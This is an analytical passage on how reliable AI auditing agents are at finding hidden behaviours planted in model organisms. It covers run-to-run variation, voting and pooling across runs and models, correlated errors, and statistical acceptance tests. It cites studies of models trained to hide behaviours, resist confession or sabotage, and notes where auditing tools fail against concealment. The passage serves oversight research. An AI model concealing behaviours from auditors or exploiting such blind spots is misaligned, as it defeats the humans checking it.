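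| 3 | An odd number of these hold: cloth interior, used condition, front-wheel drive | 47% |
| 4 | 18 to 27 or 40 to 45 miles per gallon | 57% |
| 5 | Cloth interior and a price below $80,000, or leather and a price of $25,000 to $60,000 | 77% |

No run found the true rule or even mentioned horsepower. Three runs included price, which is not part of the true rule. Zhong and colleagues built their rules so that each answer applies to 40% to 60% of cases, so run 3 did no better than guessing. A developer who ran the agent once could have received anything from a useful approximation to a useless rule.

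On the easy model, the agent was not strictly deterministic but met the correctness-based reading in all five runs. On the hard model, it failed both readings. These results suggest that an agent varies most, and is most likely to be wrong, when the evidence fits several explanations. But Wang and colleagues presented these models as examples, so the table shows that such variation occurs but not how common it is. For their main analysis, they ran every trial five times, discarded the best and worst results, and averaged the other three.

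The ten decisions and the tool's output were the same in every run, so all of this variation arose in a single step. An agent that also chooses its own experiments has more steps at which its runs can differ.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) studied an agent of that kind in *AuditBench*. For each of 14 hidden behaviours, they trained four versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have the behaviour and not to confess to it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and then named ten possible behaviours. Another language model judged whether any of the ten was right. The researchers ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set of tools.

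When the agent could only chat with the subject model, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs overall. It found a behaviour related to animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17 of 64.

These totals mix two kinds of variation. With 16 runs on each of four models, 17 successes cannot mean that the agent always succeeded on some models and always failed on the rest, so its results on at least one model must have varied. If its chance of success on a model is *p*, the probability that two independent runs disagree is

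2*p*(1 − *p*).

If all four models that deferred to users were equally hard, *p* would be about 0.27 and two runs would disagree 39% of the time, but if nearly all the successes came from one model, two runs would rarely disagree. For the behaviour related to animal welfare, the same formula gives a disagreement rate of at most 12%.

If an agent finds a behaviour with probability *p*, two runs never disagree when *p* is 0 or 1. An agent that improves from finding a behaviour 5% of the time to finding it half the time therefore becomes much more useful but much less repeatable.

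### Research agents as a comparison

There is little repeated-run data on interpretability agents. Research agents in other fields do comparable work, because they also choose analyses, interpret the results and commit to a conclusion. The figures that follow come from those agents, not from interpretability tools, and are given for comparison.

The closest match is *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* (Liu, November 2026), which gave agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. Each agent had to build a forecasting model and say whether it would beat the historical average. In some data sets nothing predicted the returns, so the right answer was "no", the equivalent of a clean verdict.

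Liu ran the agents three times on each of 40 data sets. Two runs on identical data reached opposite conclusions 12% of the time for Claude Opus 5.5, 15% for GPT-6.1 Sol and 20% for GPT-6.1 Terra. Differences between runs on the same data accounted for 26%, 41% and 46% of the variance in a single decision, respectively. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026), a paper on damage caused by AI agents, cites a similar result from earlier work, in which about half of the variance in agents' scores lay between runs rather than between tasks. The paper argues that audits with one run per task cannot detect this kind of failure.

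The older open model Qwen3-32B did much worse. Its three runs all agreed on only 15% of the 20 data sets with a real signal. Three coin tosses all give the same result 25% of the time, so on a sample this small its conclusions were about as repeatable as chance.

Coding agents' results change between runs at a similar rate, even at temperature zero. *WatchPoint* (2026) compares two runs of the same coding model on 980 web-development tasks, and 11.5% of the tasks passed in one run but failed in the other. For a second model, the figure was 12.7%.

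Rates over many cases vary less between runs than single verdicts do. When Liu reran Sol and Terra on the 110 data sets without a signal, the share of wrong positive conclusions changed only from 16% to 20% for Sol and from 44% to 41% for Terra. *ReproRepo* (2026), a test of agents that look for reproducibility problems in research code, similarly reports that overall scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of at most 2.7 percentage points. A developer may therefore get a steady estimate of a miss rate even if many single verdicts change between runs.

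In some tasks, most results repeat closely but a few change a great deal. Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, had an agent built on Claude Fable 5 extract experimental limits on dark matter from physics papers. They ran it twice on 100 papers and could compare the results for 92. The agent's error typically changed by about half a percent, but for seven papers it changed by a factor of at least 1.26. The two largest changes came from different choices about the physics, not from misreading a graph. An interpretability agent's results could vary in the same way.

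How much an agent varies also depends on its language model. *DecoyCount* (2026) tests models on counting tasks with images. The standard deviation between runs ranged from 0.19 percentage points for GPT-6 Astra under one condition to 2.47 for Kimi K3 under another. Each figure comes from only three runs, so the ratio between them is imprecise, but Kimi K3 varied most under every condition. A developer therefore cannot apply one agent's repeatability figure to another agent.

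### Changes to the prompt and scaffold

Liu also measured the effect of adding one sentence about earlier research to the agents' instructions. The agents received either the original or the extended instructions on 160 simulated data sets, some with a real signal and some without. The table shows how often each agent concluded that its model would beat the average.

| Added sentence | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6.1 Terra |
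|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction is very unlikely to work | 32% | 19% | 34% |
| None | 46% | 38% | 68% |
| Earlier research found a genuine signal | 61% | 59% | 87% |

A sensible analyst also takes earlier research into account, so the encouraging sentence could reasonably have some effect. But the data were the same in every row, and the sentence also led to more positive conclusions where there was no signal. Audit prompts should therefore leave out such remarks. If a developer tells the agent that earlier checks found no problems, a clean verdict may become more likely even though the agent has no new evidence about the subject model.

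An instruction about the standard of proof had an even larger effect. Liu told the agents to report success only if they could reject, at the 5% significance level, the hypothesis that there was no signal, allowing for everything they had tried. False positives fell to between 0% and 3%, but the share of real signals missed rose from 41% to 94% for Sol, from 29% to 85% for Terra, and from 26% to 55% for Opus. Someone might add such an instruction to an interpretability agent's prompt to reduce false positives, and an assessor who checked only false positives would approve it without noticing any rise in missed signals.

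Changing the scaffold can matter as much as changing the language model. In Yuan and Ramanathan's study, Claude Fable 5 met the standard for accuracy in 52.6% of comparisons when it worked as an agent free to choose its method, but in only 20.9% when it followed a fixed sequence of steps. *BIABench* (2026) compares six agents that analyse microscope images, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol. On the best of three attempts, five of the six scored within 0.04 of each other, while their worst attempts differed by 0.18. The scaffold seems to have mainly affected how often the agents failed, not what they could do on a good run. A developer who shows an assessor only one successful investigation would therefore hide the main difference between a good scaffold and a poor one.

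In *AuditBench*, three techniques for drawing information out of the subject model barely improved the agent's success rate of about 35% when the agent had to write every prompt itself. When Sheshadri and colleagues had an auxiliary model generate many varied prompts for the same techniques, the success rate rose to between 52% and 58%. This change was meant to improve results, but it confirms that a version record has to cover the scaffold as well as the language model.

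Adding a tool can also make an agent consistently worse. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models to let a patient's age, race or sex bias their medical answers, and had an agent look for the bias. On one model with an age bias, the agent scored between 3 and 3.33 out of 5 in all three runs without interpretability tools, because it found that the model favoured aggressive treatment.

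The researchers then added honesty steering, which changes the model's internal activity to make its answers more honest. All three runs scored 1, the lowest possible score. One steered answer had wrongly mentioned the drug lithium, and the agent pursued a theory about lithium and bipolar disorder. It did not test the patient's age in any run. A developer who judged the agent by the agreement between runs would have preferred the version with steering, even though it failed.

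### Variation that comes from the scoring

Some of the variation in these studies comes from the scoring rather than the tool. A clear example is the Pythia feature for which the explainer gave nearly identical descriptions that received very different simulation scores.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports two such effects in tests of whether models choose murder or data theft in simulated scenarios. Two models appeared to differ by 0.083 in their rate of harmful choices when researchers tested them in different batches, but by only 0.002 when they tested them in the same session. An earlier grader, GPT-4.1, had also flagged about twice as many murders as it should have, and the size of the error depended on which model it was grading. Anyone who compared the original numbers would have mistaken measurement errors for differences between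 the models.

An unreliable grader could contribute to this variation. Suppose a language model decides whether a report matches the planted behaviour and gets 5% of its decisions wrong at random. If the agent writes the same report twice, the grader will give the two copies different marks in 9.5% of cases (2 × 0.05 × 0.95). That is not far below the 12% disagreement that Liu measured for Claude Opus 5.5.

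Graders can be less accurate than that. For *ReproRepo*, a person reviewed 100 matches that a language model had made between an agent's findings and known problems, and rejected 16. A grader may make such errors consistently, in which case it grades identical reports the same way. But it may still accept one wording of a finding and reject another, which makes the agent seem to vary when only its phrasing did.

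Scoring cannot explain all of the variation. Liu's agents chose from a fixed list of conclusions, so when two agents reached opposite conclusions, the difference did not come from a grader's interpretation. A reader can also see that the five rules Wang and colleagues recorded for the harder car-buying model differ in substance. Scoring affects the results most when the output is free text, which is another reason for a developer to have the agent fill in a form with a fixed set of verdicts. Where a grader is unavoidable, the developer can have it mark the same report several times to measure how much of the variation comes from the grader. Wang and colleagues did part of this in their medical audits, where the grader marked every report three times and they averaged the marks.

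### Missing measurements

The subject models in these interpretability studies had between 160 million and 70 billion parameters. None was a frontier model whose release would depend on an audit, and it is hard to say whether results for such models would vary more or less. A larger subject model probably has more features and more plausible explanations for its behaviour, which gives an agent more ways to diverge. But the agents ran on models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and newer ones may be more consistent, as the gap between Qwen3-32B and the commercial models in Liu's study suggests.

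There is also little evidence about how consistently agents judge models that have no planted behaviour. The agent in *AuditBench* always had to name ten possible behaviours, so it could not report that it had found nothing. The agent in the medical audits could call a model clean, but every model it examined had a planted bias. Neither study therefore shows how often an agent would correctly call a model clean on one run and raise a false alarm on the next. Explanations of ordinary features are even harder to check, because nobody has a list of correct answers to compare them with.

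These studies also did not test whether rewording an interpretability agent's prompt without changing its meaning would change the agent's verdict. Van der Ben and colleagues came closest, but they paraphrased a feature's description, not an agent's instructions. Such a test also requires repeated runs with the same prompt, to measure how often the agent disagrees with itself. If it does so in 15% of pairs under identical conditions, it will also disagree in about 15% of pairs after a rewording that has no effect, and a tester who had not measured the first rate would wrongly attribute the disagreement to the rewording.

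A developer could answer all three questions with one experiment. The agent would investigate each of 20 model organisms and 20 controls five times under identical conditions, five times with harmlessly reworded prompts, and five times with newly sampled texts, making 600 investigations in all. The identical runs would measure repeatability. If pairs of runs with different prompts disagreed more often than pairs of identical runs, the excess would be the effect of the wording. The same comparison would give the effect of the sampled texts. The developer would also need to report the miss rate for each set of runs.

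## Combining repeated runs and different models

If one run of an interpretability agent describes insecure code and the next reports no problems, the developer can run the agent several more times and combine the results. Extra runs can find much of what a single run misses, but only if different runs miss different things.

### Voting and pooling

Suppose each run finds a planted behaviour 70% of the time and raises a false alarm on 5% of control models. Suppose also that the runs are independent, so the result of one run on a model does not change the chances for the next. If each run reports a problem with probability *p*, the probability that at least *k* of *n* runs do so is

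Σ*ⱼ* C(*n*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ʲ,

where *j* goes from *k* to *n* and C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* runs out of *n*. For five runs, the formula gives these results:

| Rule for reporting a problem | Finds the planted behaviour | False alarm on a control |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 70% | 5% |
| Any of five runs | 99.8% | 23% |
| At least two of five | 97% | 2.3% |
| Majority (three of five) | 84% | 0.1% |
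| All five | 17% | Almost 0% |

A majority vote reduces both misses and false alarms but still misses 16% of planted behaviours. Pooling, which means reporting anything that any run finds, almost eliminates misses but raises a false alarm on nearly one control in four. The two-of-five rule produces fewer misses and fewer false alarms than a single run. If one model in ten has a problem, pooling is better than the two-of-five rule only when a miss is more than about 65 times as harmful as a false alarm, which may well be true of a release decision.

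Majority voting makes results worse when single runs usually fail. If each run finds the behaviour only 30% of the time, a majority of five runs finds it 16% of the time, while at least one of the five finds it 83% of the time.

A vote on free-text reports also needs a rule for what counts as agreement. If three runs report three different problems in a control model, a vote on the verdict alone comes out as "problem", even though no two runs reported the same one. The developer could require two runs to report the same behaviour, which would probably remove more false alarms than the table suggests.

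A second agent can instead merge all five reports and decide which findings to keep. If this agent keeps a true finding 90% of the time and a false one 20% of the time, the combined system finds about 90% of planted behaviours and raises a false alarm on about 5% of controls. To achieve rates like these, the merging agent has to examine the evidence, because if it only counts reports, it will discard a correct finding that a single run made.

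Combining runs also changes repeatability. Two single runs on a model organism disagree 42% of the time, compared with 27% for two majority votes and 0.5% for two pooled results. On controls, pooling raises disagreement from 9.5% to 35%, because false alarms become common enough to occur in one batch of five runs but not in the next. An ensemble can make verdicts much more stable, but the agent is deterministic only if the developer also pins the seeds and controls the arithmetic.

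### Random and systematic misses

All these figures treat a miss as bad luck that the next run may not share. A tool can have the same 70% average for a very different reason. Imagine one that always finds 70% of behaviours and never finds the other 30%, perhaps because it lacks the experiment that would reveal them. Most real tools probably lie somewhere between the two, like the one in the middle row here:

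| Tool | One run | Any of five runs | Two runs agree on a model organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finds every behaviour 70% of the time | 70% | 99.8% | 58% |
| Never finds 20% of behaviours, finds each of the others 87.5% of the time | 70% | 80% | 83% |
| Never finds 30% of behaviours, always finds the others | 70% | 70% | 100% |

Repeated runs add no information for the tool with the most consistent verdicts, and its consistency is not evidence that the verdicts are correct. Suppose one model in ten has a problem, and both the first and the last tool raise false alarms on 5% of controls, and the last tool always does so on the same ones. After one clean verdict from either tool, there is a 3.4% chance that the model has a problem. Four more clean verdicts from the first tool reduce this to about 1 in 2,900, but four more from the last tool leave it at 3.4% because they were certain to match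 its first verdict. An assessor cannot tell from five clean verdicts alone which kind of tool produced them.

The developer can tell the tools apart by running the agent repeatedly on each of many model organisms and comparing the results for each organism. With 20 organisms and five runs on each, the first and last tools would both have a 70% success rate overall. The first would be expected to succeed in all five runs on three or four organisms and would hardly ever fail in all five, while the last would succeed every time on 14 organisms and fail every time on the other 6.

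Real agents show a good deal of systematic variation between the models they test. If the basic, chat-only agent of Sheshadri and colleagues had been equally likely to succeed on every model, it would have found each behaviour in about 23 of 64 runs. Instead it found one behaviour in 60 of the 64 runs and another in 17. On one model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation, it succeeded in 1 of 16 runs. If its true rate on that model is 1 in 16, it would need 36 runs for a 90% chance of finding the behaviour. When the researchers gave the agent activation oracles, which are language models that answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded on the same model in 14 of 16 runs.

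### Anthropic's auditing agents

The best-known test of pooling in an audit is Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025). Its investigator agent could chat with the subject model, search the model's training data and use interpretability tools. The subject model had learned about flaws in the reward models, the programs that score answers during training, and its hidden goal was to do whatever it believed they would score highly. The model came from an earlier exercise in which three of four human teams discovered that goal.

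A single investigation succeeded 13% of the time. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis for the rest of the run. Anthropic ran many investigations in parallel and had an outer agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. The improvement makes sense if separate runs fixate on different hypotheses. A majority vote would not have helped, because at a 13% success rate, three or more of five independent runs would be right only about 2% of the time.

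The improvement from 13% to 42% is large, but smaller than many independent runs would produce. If each run succeeds 13% of the time, four independent runs have a 43% chance of at least one success, and ten have a 75% chance. Either the runs tended to fail together or the outer agent sometimes passed over a correct finding. The result also comes from only one subject model, which Anthropic had used while developing the agent. Because that model had a hidden goal, the 42% does not measure how often the agent raises false alarms.

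Two other agents in the study illustrate the difference between random and systematic misses. One built tests for a given behaviour and correctly separated models with the behaviour from models without it in 88% of runs. It failed mostly on a few subtle or rare behaviours. VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment* names subtle self-promotion among them and reports that the agent had five runs on each of ten models. More runs of the same kind would probably not have helped much with those behaviours. The other agent held hundreds of conversations with each subject model and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours. This is the same 70% as in the worked example, and again the average does not show whether another attempt would find the remaining three.

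Later studies also suggest that no single number of runs suits every behaviour. In *OpenAI-HuggingFace* (2026), an automated auditor tried to reproduce the four steps of a security incident in a different model, and the steps required very different numbers of audits. A developer who always uses five runs may do far more than necessary for one behaviour and far too few for another.

Pooling across different models has worked well on a related task. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) used five language models to look for defects in the tests that researchers use to evaluate AI agents. The best single model found 13 of 24 known defects, while the five together found 20, and each model found some that no other did. Pooling also meant more reports to read. In another of the paper's audits, the models produced 272 entries, of which 24 were strong possible inconsistencies. Removing duplicates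 reduced these 24 to five distinct groups.

### Independently written programs

Software engineers tried decades ago to make programs fail independently. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority output. If each program fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two given programs will both fail on one input in a million.

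Knight and Leveson (1986) tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. They were told not to discuss it with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests, and the researchers then compared its output with that of a trusted program on a million more. Of the 27 versions, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests, and six of those never failed.

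But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 tests, when about 126 would be expected if they failed independently, and eight versions failed together on two tests. Versions from different universities shared faults. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one programmer forgot the case in which the angle between them is 180 degrees. The specification was clear on this point, and the programmers had made the same mistake in a hard part of the problem.

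Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the work, and Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They had originally claimed only that several versions may be less reliable than a calculation that assumes independence predicts, not that they are useless.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They combined 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting 69 programs passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, against 115 expected. Programs from different companies' agents often failed on exactly the same inputs, mostly because they computed the wrong circle around three points.

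Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority of three, and the worst case from 10,469 to 419. However, almost a third of the possible trios failed, on an average of about 416 tests each, which is nearly the number of tests on which the widely shared fault appeared. Voting removed the unusual faults but left the common one whenever two of the three programs contained it.

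### Shared errors in language models

Language models are trained on overlapping data by similar methods, so their errors are probably correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them. Combining the best available models is therefore likely to remove fewer errors than it would if their errors were independent.

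Errors seem to overlap more among models than among people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while the figure for human forecasters is typically between 0.1 and 0.3.

One way to express the loss is the effective number of independent votes. *Hidden Clones* (2026) gives the standard formula for *n* voters whose errors have the average correlation ρ:

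*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

Nine voters with a correlation of 0.44 are worth about two independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) also found about two effective votes in a panel of nine language models that judged other models' answers. Keeping only the best judge from each of seven model families did not help. It gave 1.93 effective votes because the best judges failed on the same hard cases.

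Adding more voters does not solve this. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) gives the error rate that a majority vote approaches as the number of voters grows without limit:

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(1 − α) / √ρ).

Here α is each voter's error rate, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and ρ measures how strongly the voters' underlying tendencies to err are correlated. For a tool with a miss rate of 30%, the limit is 0 if the runs are independent, 15% if ρ is 0.25, 23% if ρ is 0.5 and 28% if ρ is 0.8. Correlation can also change which voting rule is best, according to *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026). A developer should therefore choose the rule from votes on real test cases rather than from a table that assumes independence.

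Voting often fails to beat the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, while the best model alone answered 90.5%. *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?* (2026) found that a majority vote beat the best member in only about 10% of three-model groups. *SLMJury* (2026) tested debate among models and found that no debate outperformed its strongest participant.

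However, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian law questions. The difficulty was in knowing which one. An auditor is in a better position than an exam candidate, because a finding such as "the model writes insecure code for this customer" can be tested directly. Even if the finding appears in only one run out of 15, the developer can ask the subject model for code with and without the customer's name. This favours pooling findings over voting on them in an audit, and it may be why the five models that looked for defects in benchmarks did so much better together. A clean verdict cannot be tested in this way, and 15 models that share a blind spot would all return one.

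An agent that merges several outputs can also miss the errors they share. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates less accurate models, because it accepts their wrong answers when it would have made the same mistake.

### Dissimilar tools in aviation

Aviation engineers have considered whether two different tools could replace one qualified tool. DO-330 mentions this as an alternative method of qualification but does not specify how much credit it earns. *Dissimilar tools* (Pothon, 2015) works through the cases, but it is one consultant's opinion, since the Forum for Aeronautical Software had discussed the question without reaching a consensus.

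Pothon considers two tools dissimilar only if someone has taken steps to prevent them from making the same error. Separate teams should develop the tools, or the tools should use different technical approaches. They must not share code or libraries, and neither must be able to alter the other's output. Even a shared programming language is a concern, because both tools would then depend on the same compiler or interpreter.

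How much two such tools can achieve depends on the credit the team wants:

- **Criterion 3, where the team claims credit only for the automated check.** At least one tool still needs qualification at TQL-5. Unqualified tools earn no credit however many there are, or as Pothon puts it, "n x 0 = 0 for any n".
- **Criterion 2, where the result also justifies dropping other work.** For software at levels A and B, two dissimilar tools at TQL-5 might replace one at TQL-4.

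Authorities have sometimes accepted two unqualified programs for simple jobs such as comparing two files, but Pothon considers the benefits of dissimilar tools generally very low.

Five unqualified runs of the interpretability agent therefore do not make a qualified tool. The developer can instead define the tool as the five runs plus the rule that combines them, write operational requirements for the combined verdict, and qualify the whole arrangement. Pothon accepts a similar arrangement in which a code generator and a checker count as one tool collection, because only their joint output receives credit.

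Developers have a stronger incentive to combine agents under criterion 2, because one who wants to reduce human testing after a clean verdict could avoid TQL-4 by using two dissimilar agents at TQL-5. The developer would first have to show that the agents are dissimilar, and repeated runs of one agent plainly are not. Two agents built on different companies' models share no code in the ordinary sense, but their training data overlap, and the measurements of correlated errors suggest that this overlap matters at least as much as a shared library would.

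An argument for dissimilarity therefore needs data as well as a description of how the tools differ. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment could justify the independence assumption at the extreme reliability life-critical software requires. Interpretability agents miss so much that their joint failures are much easier to count. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) offers a suitable measure. It calculates how often two models give the same wrong answer, as a share of the cases in which at least one is wrong. For two independent agents that each miss 30% of planted behaviours, the share would be about 18%. If the developer measured 60% on model organisms, the second agent would add little.

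### Where an auditor can find diversity

Changing the language model behind the agent is the easiest option. It should help with failures specific to one model, such as focusing too much on one kind of hypothesis, but probably less with behaviours that are hard for every model to generate as hypotheses.

Changing the method looks more promising. Sheshadri and colleagues trained models to give only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers while treating everyone else normally. The basic agent rarely discovered this, and none of the tools that read the models' internals helped. The agent did much better with a tool that had the models write the user's side of the conversation. The models wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, which led the agent to test how the models treated such people. The agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

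A method can be worth adding even if it is worse on average. When the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, its overall success rate fell by 4.6 percentage points. But it found the deference to users in 41 of 64 runs instead of 17, and the behaviour related to animal welfare in 37 instead of 60. If runs are independent and the four models with each behaviour are equally hard, two basic runs have a 46% chance of finding the deference and a 99.6% chance of finding the other behaviour. Replacing one of the basic runs with a Petri run changes these chances to 74% and 97%.

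The developer should keep the runs separate until the end. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the subject model about a third as often as the basic agent, and half of them used their questions to test ideas from the summaries. Giving one agent every tool and every earlier report could therefore reduce several lines of investigation to one.

Using different evidence helps more than using different methods, because two agents that read the same faulty measurements may both be misled. If the sparse autoencoder has no feature for the customer's name, every agent that relies on it has the same gap. A second autoencoder trained with another seed might fill that gap, and so might a search of the training data, which doesn't depend on an autoencoder. Anthropic found that both interpretability tools and training-data search were key to discovering its model's hidden goal.

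People are another source of diversity. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (2026), Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues report that a human working with an automated auditor identified all three models trained to sabotage Anthropic and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. The test covered only five models, and the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing.

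Diversity may help least when a model conceals its behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues trained some models on example conversations and then used the stronger of two methods to stop them from confessing. On these models, 9 of the 12 added tools did worse than the basic agent, and none improved on it by more than 2.1 percentage points. Wang and colleagues retrained existing model organisms by another method and found that the training method also affects which tools work. Two agents that seem to complement each other on easy organisms may therefore miss the same behaviours in a model that hides them well.

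## Statistical acceptance criteria

Voting and pooling change the agent's error rate, but an acceptance criterion is still needed to set the highest rate allowed. Under a statistical criterion, the developer would have to show, with stated confidence, that the tool's miss rate and false alarm rate are below stated limits for a defined use. They would no longer have to show that it gives the same output every time. For the interpretability agent, the tool operational requirements might specify that, in a named family of models, the agent misses fewer than 5% of hidden behaviours of the listed types and reports a problem in fewer than 5% of clean models, each with 95% confidence.

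Suppose one model in ten has a problem. If an agent that only just meets both limits reports no problem in a model, the chance that the model has one falls from 10% to about 0.6%. The developer can then decide whether 0.6% is low enough to release that model.

The 95% confidence level means that an agent whose miss rate is at or above the limit would pass at most 5% of the time, and the same applies to false alarms. The probability that a passing agent is good enough also depends on how many poor agents developers submit, so it is not necessarily 95%.

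### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the agent's true miss rate is *p*, and the test consists of *n* model organisms with different planted behaviours. If misses are independent, the agent finds all *n* behaviours with probability (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*. The developer wants this probability to be at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − *p*), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

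*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

For a miss rate of 5%, the right-hand side is 58.4, so the test needs 59 organisms. If the developer allows one miss, an agent can also pass by missing any one of the *n* behaviours, and the condition becomes

(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* + *np*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ*⁻¹ ≤ 0.05.

| Miss rate to rule out | Organisms, no miss allowed | Organisms, one miss allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
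| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

The same numbers apply to false alarms, with control models in place of organisms. For low rates, 3/*p* is a good approximation when no miss is allowed.

Allowing one miss raises the number of organisms required from 59 to 93, about 58% more, but a developer with a good agent may prefer the larger test because the agent is more likely to pass it. An agent with a true miss rate of 1% is well inside a 5% limit, yet it would pass the 59-organism test, which allows no misses, only 55% of the time. It would pass the 93-organism test 76% of the time, and a test with 124 organisms and two allowed misses 87% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing the 59-organism test, an agent needs a miss rate below about 0.2%.

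A few successes without a miss are weak evidence of a low miss rate. The auditors in the study by Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues caught three saboteurs out of three, which shows, at 95% confidence, only that their miss rate is below 63%. Other published agents miss far more than 5% of the time. The agent by Sheshadri and colleagues missed over 40% of the time even with an auxiliary model writing its prompts. It would have practically no chance of finding 59 behaviours in a row, which is what it would take to show a miss rate below 5% at the same confidence.

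### Repeated runs on one organism

Organisms take work to build, so a developer might run the agent five times on each of 12 organisms and count 60 successes as a pass. But if the agent always gives the same result on a given organism, the 48 extra runs were bound to succeed once the first 12 had. The developer then has 12 cases, which show only that the miss rate is below 22%.

The US Department of Defense's handbook on inspecting engines and airframes for cracks, *MIL-HDBK-1823A* (2009), illustrates the mistake with a barrel of red and green apples. Someone draws one apple, and five inspectors call it red. The four repeat inspections add no information about the share of red apples in the barrel.

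An agent whose misses are partly random falls between these extremes, because a second run on the same organism can turn out differently. How much the extra runs are worth depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, here the share of the variance in results that comes from lasting differences between organisms. By the formula for voters with correlated errors, *m* runs on each of *N* organisms are worth about

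*Nm* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent cases. If the developer runs the agent five times on each of 60 organisms and ρ is 0.6, the 300 runs are worth 300/3.4, or about 88 cases. The first run on each organism provides 60 of these, and the other 240 runs add only 28. Even with unlimited runs, the total could not exceed 100.

The value of 0.6 is an assumption. Van der Ben and colleagues measured correlations from 0.07 to 0.93 for one model's detection scores, and at those two values 300 runs would be equivalent to about 234 and 64 cases. A developer would have to measure ρ for the agent itself, which is impossible if the agent succeeds in every run, because the results then do not vary. It is therefore safer to count organisms instead of runs.

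Model organisms can also be near-copies of each other. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with only 14 different behaviours among them. Wang and colleagues audited 163 models with biased medical judgement, each of which had one of the same three biases. An agent that cannot come up with a particular bias as a hypothesis will probably miss it in every model that has it, so those 163 models may provide little more evidence than three cases would for a claim about hidden behaviours in general.

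### Repeated attempts at the test

An agent with a true miss rate of exactly 5% passes the 59-case test 4.8% of the time. If the developer may try ten seeds or ten versions of the prompt and submit whichever one passes, the chance rises to

1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ ≈ 39%.

This result assumes that the attempts are independent. If all the agent's misses are systematic, trying again with a new seed produces the same misses and gains the developer nothing, although a new prompt could still change which behaviours the agent misses. The developer could account for ten attempts by making each one harder to pass. If each attempt uses 104 organisms and allows no misses, the chance of passing at least one of the ten stays below 5%.

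Extending a failed test has a smaller effect of the same kind. Suppose the agent misses one of 59 behaviours, and the developer then adds 34 organisms and applies the rule for 93 cases, which allows one miss. Either rule would be sound alone, but applying the second only after failing the first gives an agent with a 5% miss rate a 7.5% chance of passing overall.

It seems more reasonable to repair the agent and test it again, but results on the old organisms cannot provide the evidence needed to accept it. In *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Daniels and Tudor (2022) compare a program that runs for 10,000 hours without failing with one that fails ten times in 10,000 hours and has each fault fixed. Neither program has a known fault at the end, but they would expect further failures only from the second. A developer who adds a line to the prompt after each miss will eventually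 have an agent that finds all 59 behaviours, mostly because they have fitted the prompt to those behaviours.

The crack-inspection handbook treats a retest as a new experiment. After a failure, the contractor and the customer review the possible causes, and the contractor writes a new test plan with the proposed remedies. The handbook also warns against letting inspectors become familiar with the test specimens and against tuning the procedure to get a high score. It allows a small, separate training set for practice.

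The developer therefore has to fix a good deal before the first run. The entries in this table are invented:

| Decision | Example | What could happen if the developer decided later |
|---|---|---|
| Version and settings | The full version record, with each seed computed from the subject model's checksum | They could choose a lucky seed or prompt |
| Use | One family of models, five types of behaviour | They could drop the type that the agent missed |
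| Limits | 5% for misses and for false alarms, at 95% confidence | They could move the limit to fit the result |
| Cases | 93 organisms and 93 controls, with one error allowed in each group | They could extend the test after a miss |
| Combination of runs | Five runs, two of which must report the same behaviour | They could pick the voting rule that scored best |
| Grading | A correct report names both the behaviour and its trigger | They could count a vague report as a success |
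| Crashed runs | A crash counts as a miss unless the log shows a hardware fault | They could rerun only the cases that went badly |
| Further attempts | None without a new plan and new organisms | They could keep trying until the agent passes |

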